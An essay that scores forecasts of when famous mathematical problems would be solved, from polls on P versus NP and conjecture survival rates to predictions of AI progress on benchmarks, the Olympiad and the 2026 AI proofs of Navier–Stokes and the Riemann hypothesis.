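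Anyone forecasting when a problem will be settled should say in advance whether to count a proof that the standard axioms can't decide it. The first of Hilbert's 23 problems, for example, is whether there is an infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. By 1963, Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute that such a size exists.

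The best example of good judgement is the prediction that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "everyone agreed" on this. He was speaking two weeks after the problem was apparently solved, so he may have remembered the consensus as firmer than it was. But people had clearly been closing in on the problem, including Buckmaster and Alpöge.

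In early September OpenAI set its model to work on all six open Millennium problems, and the solution it announced was to Navier–Stokes, the favourite. By chance alone, the favourite would be solved first one time in six. But the problems didn't have equal chances, because OpenAI used 130 billion of its roughly 300 billion tokens (units of generated text) on Navier–Stokes, and it had heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Mathematicians had also done far more preparatory work on some problems than on others, though knowing where that work is most advanced is part of judging which problem will be solved next.

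Few people expected the Riemann proof. Jonathan Keating had not expected even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to be proved in his lifetime, and he called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). He had learned six weeks earlier that he was too pessimistic, but evidently remained so. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035, and that Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI might be able to prove it by 2050. The 2026 proof is consistent with Tao's suggestion, but nobody can score his forecast because "might be able to" could mean 20% or 80%.

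### Fifty years of guesses about P versus NP

Stories like these are a biased sample because people pick the interesting ones. Predictions about P versus NP are better recorded. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has asked his colleagues about the problem three times and published all their answers.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, it is easy to check that a given set of numbers from a long list adds up to zero, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a set. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed it in the early 1970s, and it was still open in early December 2026.

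Gasarch (2002) received 100 responses to *The P=?NP Poll*, and 79 respondents either predicted when the P versus NP problem would be solved or said "never". Seventeen chose 2019 or earlier, and all were wrong. They included Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, who said 2012, and László Lovász, who said 2017. The median answer was in the 2030s.

Several respondents had been wrong before. As a graduate student in the mid-1970s, Michael Sipser predicted that the problem would be solved by the end of the century and bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold on it. After paying up, he guessed it would be solved around 2025, but added "No more bets, however." Jim Owings had expected a solution by 2000, but by 2002 he thought it would take at least fifty more years and might never happen. Jeff Hirst remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for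 sure".

Others declined to guess. Andrew Yao said he didn't even have an educated guess, and Avi Wigderson thought too little was known about what was relevant. Lance Fortnow gave 2050 but called any such guess meaningless.

Even a carefully worded answer could be confusing. Robert Tarjan estimated that the problem had a half-life of 25 to 50 years, but wouldn't bet on a solution before 2100. With 98 years left until 2100, a half-life of 50 years implies a 74% chance of a solution by then, and 25 years implies 93%. He should therefore have been willing to bet on a solution at even odds, unless he didn't trust his estimate.

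The later results, in Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, seem to show optimism falling and then recovering. The share of all respondents who expected a solution before 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. Gasarch was amazed by the last figure, because there had been little or no progress since 2012. But the 2019 poll was an online form, on which nobody answered "don't know". If we leave those answers out of the earlier polls, the recovery doesn't reach the original level:

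| Poll | Before 2100 | Later or never | No opinion | Share before 2100, among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 62 | 17 | 21 | 78% |
| 2012 | 81 | 63 | 8 | 56% |
| 2019 | 84 | 40 | 0 | 68% |

Lipton says that confidence in P ≠ NP has been increasing, from 61% to 83% to 88%. But among people who chose one of the two answers, the share choosing P ≠ NP was 87%, 91% and 88%. The overall figure rose mainly because fewer people said that they didn't know or that the usual axioms can't settle the question.

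In 2019 Gasarch also separated out the people known to have thought seriously about the problem. These experts were more likely than the others to believe that P ≠ NP (99% against 87%), but less likely to expect a solution before 2100 (55% against 69%). The problem is still open, so we don't know whether the experts are right about either.

In 2019 Fortnow answered that the solution time follows a Poisson distribution, "so I'll always say 50 years in the future". This position is coherent. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a problem that stays open for another decade is no closer to being solved, and the forecast date should move a decade later.

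### How long conjectures stay open

Researchers have tested whether open problems are solved at a constant rate. In 2010 New Scientist used the time taken to solve 18 problems to estimate a 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. This estimate is flawed because it left out problems that were still open, which makes problems seem to take less time to solve than they do.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used Wikipedia's list of conjectures. After they removed 16 with uncertain dates, 144 were left, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were still open. A constant solution rate of 1% a year fitted the data about as well as the three other kinds of curve they tried. That rate means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data allowed any meaningful conclusion, because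 the number of mathematicians had grown so much, and the number of new conjectures with it. The growth in conjectures makes solutions look faster than they are, because recent conjectures are the most numerous and can be on the solved list only if they were solved quickly. A conjecture from 1990, for example, could be on the list in 2012 only if it took 22 years or less.

They nevertheless gave a best guess of 41% for P versus NP by 2024, which looks like a mistake. At 1% a year, 41% is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years. By 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11%. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but even doubling the rate to 2% gives only about 21%. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024, so the Brier scores are 0.25 for New Scientist,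 0.17 for the published 41% and 0.01 for the corrected 11%.

The other study is by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence relevant to forecasting AI. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal explains that the group recorded conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group then used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

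A small example shows how the method uses problems that are still open. Suppose we follow ten conjectures. One is solved 20 years after it was posed, so nine-tenths stay open past that age. Five others were posed only 40 years ago and are still open, so we drop them from the calculation after age 40 because we don't know what happens to them later. One of the remaining four is solved at age 50, so three-quarters of those stay open. The estimated chance of staying open past age 50 is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. Counting two solved out of ten would give 80%.

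On the real data this gave a curve close to a constant rate, with a half-life of 117 years. The hazard rate, which is the chance that a problem open at the start of a year is solved during it, is then 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about 0.6%. We can apply both studies to the seven Millennium problems over the 26 years from 2000 to 2026:

| | AI Impacts | Hisano and Sornette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life | 117 years | 69 years |
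| Hazard rate | 0.6% a year | 1% a year |
| Chance that a given problem falls in 26 years | 14% | 23% |
| Expected number solved out of seven | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Before September 2026, exactly one of the seven had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture. This matches the AI Impacts figure almost perfectly but is weak evidence for it. At a hazard rate of 0.6% a year, there was a 34% chance that none of the seven would be solved and a 26% chance that two or more would be, and a single solution is also quite likely at a rate of 1%. The comparison is also not fully independent, because such famous problems were probably on the Wikipedia lists.

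If both of the autumn's proofs count, two of the six remaining problems were solved in one year, which fits neither rate. The chance of two or more being solved in a given year is about one in two thousand at a rate of 0.6% a year, and about one in seven hundred at 1%. These figures assume that the problems are solved independently, which is clearly false when the same new tool can be used on several of them. A rate estimated from the past is useful only while mathematicians keep working in roughly the same way.

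### Do old problems last longer?

A constant rate implies that a problem's age doesn't matter. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, compares this with a rule under which age does matter, taken from the controversial Doomsday argument about the survival of humanity. Suppose you come across a problem at a random moment between when it is posed and when it is solved. The fraction of that time already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A problem of age *t* therefore has a chance of *x*/(*t* + *x*) of being solved in the next *x* years, so older problems should stay open longer.

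In 2000 the Riemann hypothesis was 141 years old, and P versus NP was 29. Under the rule, the Riemann hypothesis had a 26/167 (16%) chance of being solved by 2026, and P versus NP had a 26/55 (47%) chance. The constant rate from AI Impacts gives both problems 14%. Only the older problem was solved, which counts slightly against the rule, but one pair of problems isn't enough to decide between the two models.

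The rule's main weakness is its false assumption that people first hear of problems at random moments. Lipton heard of P versus NP within months of its appearance because he worked in the field. If that had been a random moment, the problem would almost certainly not have lasted as long as it has.

### Which errors get noticed

Hilbert's lecture is famous because he was wrong. If the three problems had been solved in the order he expected, Siegel might not have told the story. We therefore can't count famous failed predictions to find out how often mathematicians are wrong.

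The timing of failures also causes a less obvious bias. A prediction that a problem will be solved by 2012 fails if the problem is still open when 2012 ends, but a prediction that it will outlast the century can fail early only if someone solves it. So while a problem remains open, all the visible failures are by optimists, like the seventeen in Gasarch's poll. Once it is solved, attention shifts to the pessimists. In December 2026, the record makes experts on P versus NP look too optimistic and experts on the Riemann hypothesis look too pessimistic, but this would happen even if both groups were equally good at forecasting.

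There is a fairer way to check for optimism, which is to compare everyone's answers with the long-run rates. In the 2002 poll, 22% of those with an opinion expected a solution by the end of 2019, and 78% expected one before 2100. The AI Impacts rate gives 10% and 44%, and the 1% rate gives 17% and 63%. The respondents were more optimistic than either. In 2019 the experts' 55% was almost exactly what a 1% rate implies for the 81 years to 2100, which is 56%. (The share of people who name an early date isn't quite a probability, but it is the closest thing the polls provide.)

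The long-run rates also come from a selected group of problems. A question answered within a month hardly ever gets a name or a Wikipedia page. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to resolve. Bergal adds that some problems may become notable because they are especially hard, and that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved. The hazard rate of 0.6% therefore applies to famous problems and would be far too low for the questions that mathematicians give their doctoral students.

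Predictions also influence what people work on. Béla Bollobás told Gasarch that he and Charles Read once thought they had settled P versus NP, and celebrated before they found a fatal mistake. He hadn't returned to the problem in fifteen years, partly because he might waste a year on it. According to International Business Times, many experts spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no clear path to a solution. If everyone who could solve a problem thinks it is hopeless, it will stay open and they will seem to have been right. A newcomer, or a machine for which a lost year matters less, may then find the problem easier than experts expected.

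### Order is easier to judge than dates

Some of the difficulty of predicting dates is unavoidable. If an expert knew that problem A had a 5% chance of being solved each year and problem B had a 1% chance, she could say with about 83% confidence that A would be solved first, since 5/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.83. But she couldn't say much about when. A would have a 50% chance of being solved between about 6 and 28 years from now, a 25% chance of being solved sooner and a 25% chance of taking longer. For a problem with a half-life of 117 years, the equivalent range is 49 to 234 years. Even if Hilbert had known the exact odds, he couldn't have told his students with any confidence which proofs they would live to see.

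Mathematicians don't know the odds of solving an open problem, and their guesses in polls vary widely. In 2002, respectable theorists predicted that P versus NP would be solved as early as 2004 and as late as 3000. The record gives little reason to trust any expert's date for the solution of a famous problem, whether early or late.

There is better evidence that mathematicians can rank problems, but not much of it. They were right about Navier–Stokes, but Hilbert was wrong about all three of his pairs. Everyday research suggests more skill than these two cases do. Supervisors regularly pick problems they expect a student to finish in a few years, and they are usually right. They find out within those few years, whereas Hilbert would have had to wait until 2026. Their success rate overstates their skill, though, because they can replace a problem that turns out to be too hard.

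An answer to Gasarch's first poll by Andy Klapper of the University of Kentucky suggests that such judgements are more worth listening to when a problem has a programme of attack, meaning a list of steps that would settle it if somebody could carry them out. Klapper said that P versus NP had no such programme, and contrasted it with Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Navier–Stokes had something like a programme before September 2026, since several groups were trying to construct a flow that breaks down and could see roughly what remained to be done. This was a good reason to expect it to be solved before the others. The lack of a programme is a much weaker reason to expect a long wait. In 1920 nobody had one for 2^√2, and Kuzmin published a proof only ten years later.

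## How forecasts of AI in mathematics have turned out

To predict when a machine will solve an open problem, a forecaster has to judge both how hard the problem is, as Hilbert did, and how fast machines will improve. People have made such predictions since the 1950s. The early ones were too optimistic, while most from the 2020s have been too pessimistic, some by decades. A surprising number of the recent ones haven't resolved yet because of their detailed conditions.

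### Ten years from 1958

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They gave the same deadline for a computer to become world chess champion.

Neither had happened by 1968. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem needed a computer, but they devised the proof themselves. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about whether three simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A program by William McCune proved it in 1996 after several days of computing, and a computer beat the world chess champion a year later. Both events therefore came nearly thirty years after the deadline, even if we count the Robbins conjecture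 as important, which few people would. On a strict reading, "discover" means that the machine must also come up with the statement. If Yang-Hui He is right that no major machine conjecture has passed the Birch Test, the prediction read this way is still unfulfilled after 68 years.

Later forecasters allowed more time. In an essay of 2000, Gowers asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, and thought it quite possible that computers would by then be better than people at proving theorems. Around 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted that within a decade a computer system would match the best human mathematicians at solving problems. He later brought the date forward to 2026. His prediction looks the best of the long-range ones, but he did not say how to test for a "match". One could cite the Riemann proof in its favor, but many of the "moderately interesting" problems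 in Epoch AI's collection were still open in the autumn.

### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The best model they tested solved 6.9%. They estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, reaching 40% would take a model with about 10³⁵ parameters (its adjustable numbers), which nobody could build.

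Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who had worked on the benchmark, then commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Their median forecast was 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected the problems to stay hard for longer.

On 30 June 2022 the best score was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva. The model had 540 billion parameters, about 10²³ times fewer than the extrapolation required. Google trained it on mathematical papers and web pages, had it write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. Forecasters had predicted roughly that score for June 2025, by which time the best models scored well above 90%.

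### Gold at the Olympiad

In February 2022 two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the International Mathematical Olympiad to test a broader disagreement. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought it might improve abruptly. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores.

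Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but neither he nor Christiano thought the outcome likely. Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest update from one of the best-known bets about AI.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of those contests. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, but the exception applied that year, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. In 2025 both gold-level systems failed problem 6. By Christiano's definition, the 4% forecast was a good one, although many people would remember AlphaProof's result as having refuted it.

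A larger group of 169 people answered a similar question between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks, including MATH, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability each time. However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

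Even a forecast about a medal depends on the exact terms of the question. The trading firm XTX Markets has offered a prize for Olympiad gold that only a publicly shared model can win. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) pools forecasts of the year the prize will be won, and in July 2025 it showed a 17% chance for 2025. Two companies announced gold that month, but with models they had not released, and nobody won the prize that year. The percentages for 2025, 2026, 2027 and "2028 or later" added up to 108.6%, although they should total 100% because only one of these outcomes can occur.

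### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Tao, who had looked at some of the problems, expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. Epoch AI later added a harder top tier and declared it saturated in September 2026, 22 months after Tao's forecast.

Like Tao, many other experts probably underestimated how fast AI would improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In mid-2025, when the best score on the three lower tiers was 19%, the median expert expected that score to reach 75% by the end of 2030. About a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more by then, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Systems that score 90% on the top tier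 would presumably do at least as well on the lower ones, so the median expert's forecast was probably more than four years too late.

If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute's rules call for the official result to come from a test on the set as it stood in April 2025. Epoch AI's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so a model tested on the old set might lose marks for correct answers.

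### What mathematicians said from 2023 to 2026

Few mathematicians gave probabilities, so most of their forecasts can only be judged right or wrong, and many cannot be judged at all. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years, but he gave a very wide range. He ruled out the next year and was almost certain it would happen within a hundred.

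Tao did not expect AI to do unassisted research within three to four years, or by 2027 or 2028. The October 2026 release, in which almost all the proofs came from a simple prompt, seems to have proved him wrong about two years after he spoke. He could reply that research includes choosing the problems, and people had posed all the problems in the release.

The interviewees also made predictions about formalizing proofs and generating conjectures. Borcherds told Epoch AI that AI was close to being able to formalize "an awful lot of human mathematics", and Tao thought that within about five years he might explain a proof to an assistant that would formalize it. Both were right, and Tao's estimate was cautious, since Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem by autumn 2026. Chen thought language models would be "really, really good" at generating conjectures because they know many fields,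 whereas people mostly rely on chance meetings at conferences. On He's account of the record so far, that was too optimistic. Such an error was unusual for the period, when most people underestimated how soon machines would find proofs.

Tao's forecasts have mostly been right about what would happen, and their errors have been about timing. In 2023 he wrote that by 2026 AI, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Many mathematicians would now agree, though perhaps not about "trustworthy". Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* quotes him as expecting AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years" and solve some, including a few high-profile ones. He said this by December 2025, and less than a year later a single release dealt with 372 open problems, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026, according to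 Hvylya, he predicted that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". The Riemann proof supports that forecast, but the October release counts against it.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which implies that he put his chance of losing at 25% or less. By early 2026 he expected to lose. The bet is still open, and Litt judges which papers are good enough.

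| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | computer discovers and proves an important theorem within 10 years | no | none |
| Gowers | 2000 | computers may be better at proving theorems by 2099 | open | none |
| Szegedy | about 2019 | machine matches the best mathematicians within 10 years | open, no agreed test | none |
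| Contest forecasters | 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | none |
| Contest forecasters | 2021 | 52% on MATH in June 2025 | above 90% | none |
| Christiano | Feb 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: at most 8% | yes | 0.85 or worse |
| Yudkowsky | Feb 2022 | the same: at least 16% | yes | 0.71 or better |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | the same: 2.3% | yes | 0.95 |
| AI experts | 2022 | the same: 8.6% | yes | 0.84 |
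| Christiano | Feb 2022 | hardest Olympiad problem by 2025: 4% | no | 0.002 |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | XTX prize won in 2025: 17% | no | 0.03 |
| Tao | Nov 2024 | FrontierMath resists for several years | top tier saturated in 22 months | none |
| LEAP experts | mid-2025 | 75% on FrontierMath's lower tiers by end of 2030 | open, probably passed | none |
| Borcherds | 2024 | AI overtakes people at research in about 10 years | open | none |
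| Tao | 2024 | no unassisted research within 3 to 4 years | open, probably wrong | none |
| Litt | March 2025 | top papers by AI alone by 2030: 25% or less | open | none |

All four forecasts of Olympiad gold scored worse than 0.25, the score anyone can get by forecasting 50%. They may still have been reasonable in 2022, because an event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve.

### When has AI solved a Millennium problem?

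The LEAP panel also forecast AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, who replied between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027. The figures for 2030 and 2040 were 20% and 60%. Of these experts, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The report has no separate category for mathematicians.

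If each of the six open problems has the 0.6% yearly chance of being solved that AI Impacts found for famous conjectures, the chance that somebody solves at least one is about 8% by the end of 2027, 17% by 2030 and 42% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts were only slightly above this historical rate until 2030. Since the historical rate includes solutions found without substantial help from AI, which the question excludes, the median expert must have expected AI to make some difference, but mostly after 2030.

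For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave forecasts above 81% and another quarter gave forecasts below 30%. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so in a year or a year and a half. One sceptic cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 20 months after Hassabis's remark and 15 months after the president's.

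Hassabis's forecast was off by two months and named the wrong company. In March 2026, traders in a small market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, gave DeepMind's team a 13% chance of publishing a solution of Navier–Stokes by the end of the year. OpenAI's proof doesn't count in that market, so the low estimate may well turn out to be right, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge whether Navier–Stokes would be solved that year.

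Three phrases decide whether most of these questions have resolved.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently. Alpöge steered the early work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof probably fails the condition. Navier–Stokes is less clear, because the agents ran for 88 hours without a mathematician in charge but started from mathematicians' papers. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge's code on a website doesn't meet that requirement. The median forecast, from no more than 20 people, was December 2033 in January 2025, July 2036 in July 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. Under these conditions, a forecast of 2035 could well look wrong to the public and still win points.

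The LEAP panel's condition is that AI "substantially assist", meaning at least three out of five specialists must agree that the AI-assisted part of the solution is "original, important, and likely could not ...". The Riemann proof would probably meet this condition. Masullo's draft wouldn't change that even if it is correct, because the condition applies to the AI's part of a particular solution, and Masullo took a different route.

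The word "solved" causes the most trouble. The LEAP question resolves to "no" unless the Clay Institute reports a solution. If the institute follows its own rules, it can't recognise a solution until two years after publication. Even if a journal had printed the Riemann proof the day after its announcement, the two years would not end until November 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will probably score almost perfectly despite what happened in 2026, though the question asks only for credible reports that a solution exists, and the institute could report one before it awards a prize.

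Manifold's traders had the same difficulty. The title of Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* includes "by the end of 2028", but the market closes at the end of 2027. One trader pointed out that many unclear cases lie between a program that solves a problem alone and a mathematician who uses a computer for one step. The reply was that something like the four-colour theorem wouldn't count, which leaves most of those cases unresolved.

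The next table therefore gives two scores for each forecast, one if the proofs of autumn 2026 count and one if nothing counts before the deadline.

| Forecasters | When | Event | Forecast | Score if the proofs count | Score if nothing counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | before the Riemann proof | any further problem solved by end of 2026 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| LEAP experts | Aug–Sept 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists by end of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
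| LEAP experts | Aug–Sept 2025 | the same by end of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| LEAP experts | Aug–Sept 2025 | the same by end of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Manifold traders | May 2026 | AI solves one by end of 2027 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

An Understanding AI article on the Riemann proof reports the superforecasters' 10% second-hand. The three LEAP rows come from the same people in the same survey. If the proofs count, one event settles all three, and the scores improve from 0.81 to 0.16 only because the deadlines get longer. It would be a mistake to average these scores with other people's, or to conclude that the panel was better at forecasting 2040 than 2027.

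Other groups were more optimistic. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* a 31% chance. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* doesn't require AI, and by January 2025 it had closed at 58%, which would score 0.18 if the proofs count. That would be the best result of any forecast with a deadline before 2030. But it would be wrong to credit Metaculus as a whole, because in November 2025 a different group on the site put the median date for the next solution at September 2031, which implies a chance of at most 50% before then. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asked Metaculus users about the solver instead of the date, and they gave AI a 38% chance that month.

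Two questions resolved cleanly. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025, and the median of 73 forecasters was 1%. Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, where the AI had to be the primary solver, also said 1%. Both resolved no, so each forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001. These near-perfect scores don't help to tell good forecasters from bad ones, because nearly everybody would have said the same in the years before the deadline.

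### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

In November 2025, the median forecast of 21 Metaculus users was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059. According to thezvi, the site's forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the proof. The forecast date moved about 24 years closer in twelve months and was still nine years too late. Users probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, since many don't update old forecasts.

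Tao's suggestion of 2050 came 35 days before the announcement, but reports of his wording differ. Hindustan Times reported it as *by* 2050, which a proof in 2026 satisfies. Understanding AI reported that he speculated an AI-assisted proof might come *in* 2050, which is wrong by 24 years. The version that thezvi quotes adds that the problem needs "something beyond current AI". If those were his words, that part was wrong whether he said "by" or "in", at least if "current" includes a model that Anthropic hadn't released.

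AI systems were no better at forecasting their own progress. Asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". That forecast received a Brier score of 0.999, where 1 is the worst possible. Of the errors Claude later listed, the largest was failing to treat the question itself as a clue, since people are more likely to ask about such a proof when there are rumours of one.

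Litt also lost a bet here, separate from the one with Besiroglu. On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet him $200 at even odds that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would exist by the end of 2026. Schwartz won with less than six weeks to spare. The loss is weak evidence about Litt's forecasting, because betting against a proof at even odds makes sense whenever its probability is below 50%. If he thought the chance was 2%, his expected gain was $192, and even at a true chance of 40% he would have been right to accept.

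On 20 July 2026 a person who posts as Myk wrote a short story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, the date on which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The story also has the proof fitting in a tweet and Gödel's theorem being overturned the following February. Thousands of people write about the future of AI, so a few of them will get a date exactly right by chance.

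### Mathematicians, AI researchers, superforecasters and markets

Most of the questions depend on a single factor, how fast AI improved between 2022 and 2026, so this record is a weak basis for ranking the groups.

Suppose ten events will all happen if AI progress is fast, and none will if it is slow. The true chance of fast progress is 20%. Anna gives each event 10%, and Ben gives each 40%. Anna is closer to the truth, and over many repetitions her Brier score would average 0.17 against Ben's 0.20 (lower is better). But when progress is fast, one time in five, Ben beats her on all ten questions, by 0.36 to 0.81. If the events were independent, each with a 20% chance, all ten would happen only about once in ten million tries, and Ben winning on all ten would be overwhelming evidence that Anna's numbers were too low. Because these events either all happen or all don't, his ten wins are roughly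 as informative as a win on a single question.

The 2022 tournament is the best comparison of AI experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. On Olympiad gold, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Across that question and the three benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Because the four results are closely related, the evidence probably favours the experts by something nearer to 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios. That is still a reason to prefer the experts on questions about AI benchmarks. On the Millennium problems, the two groups were almost identical three years later, with medians for 2030 of 20.4% for the experts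 and 20.5% for the superforecasters.

Mathematicians can't be placed on this scale because no survey asked a large group of them for probabilities. The forecasts people quote come mostly from famous mathematicians, whom journalists had reason to quote regardless of their accuracy. Tsimerman's prediction that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years may yet reflect better on mathematicians as forecasters than Tao's forecast for 2050 does.

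AI researchers made the best single forecasts (Szegedy and Hassabis) and the worst early one (Simon and Newell). Researchers at companies have inside information and a product to sell. Hassabis knew how far his team had got with Navier–Stokes, but an outsider could not tell his remark from advertising. This is partly why the LEAP panel disagreed about how much weight to give it.

The sites that pool forecasts did no better than the experts overall. Several of the Metaculus medians come from about twenty people's forecasts, and traders on Manifold risk only play money. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on real-money markets raised the chance that somebody settles P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the jump was an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low. The traders also gave a 16% chance to a verified solution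 before the end of 2026, and that forecast will resolve within weeks.

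## Why these forecasts fail, and how to make better ones

The traders raised their forecast for P versus NP from 5% to more than 50% after learning that a machine, with a mathematician's help, could solve a different famous problem. They had no new information about P versus NP itself. Whether they were right to react so strongly depends on why earlier forecasts failed.

Since 2020, most of the errors have been too pessimistic. Competition problems, Olympiad gold, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis all fell sooner than most forecasters expected. If experts were only bad at judging difficulty, they should have erred in both directions about equally often, as Hilbert did. Misjudged difficulty therefore can't be the only cause.

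### Judging difficulty before there is a solution

In his interview with Epoch AI around the start of 2026, Daniel Litt said the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be "after the fact", from the structure of the finished proof. He called this a little dangerous when the solver is an AI, because people can declare that anything it solved was easy.

Hilbert's mistake about 2^√2 fits this explanation, since much of the missing idea was already in print. An episode Litt describes fits it too. In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. As Litt understands the history, people then expected a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis to follow soon, but about eighty years later it is still unproved. Litt gave roughly a 15% chance that one of the attempts to carry over Weil's proof would succeed within ten years.

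He also suggested that the last big idea usually comes not long before the complete proof. The Riemann hypothesis may be an example, because Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's determinant, six weeks before the end. But a forecaster can't use this rule without knowing which idea is the last, and Weil's idea must have looked like a good candidate.

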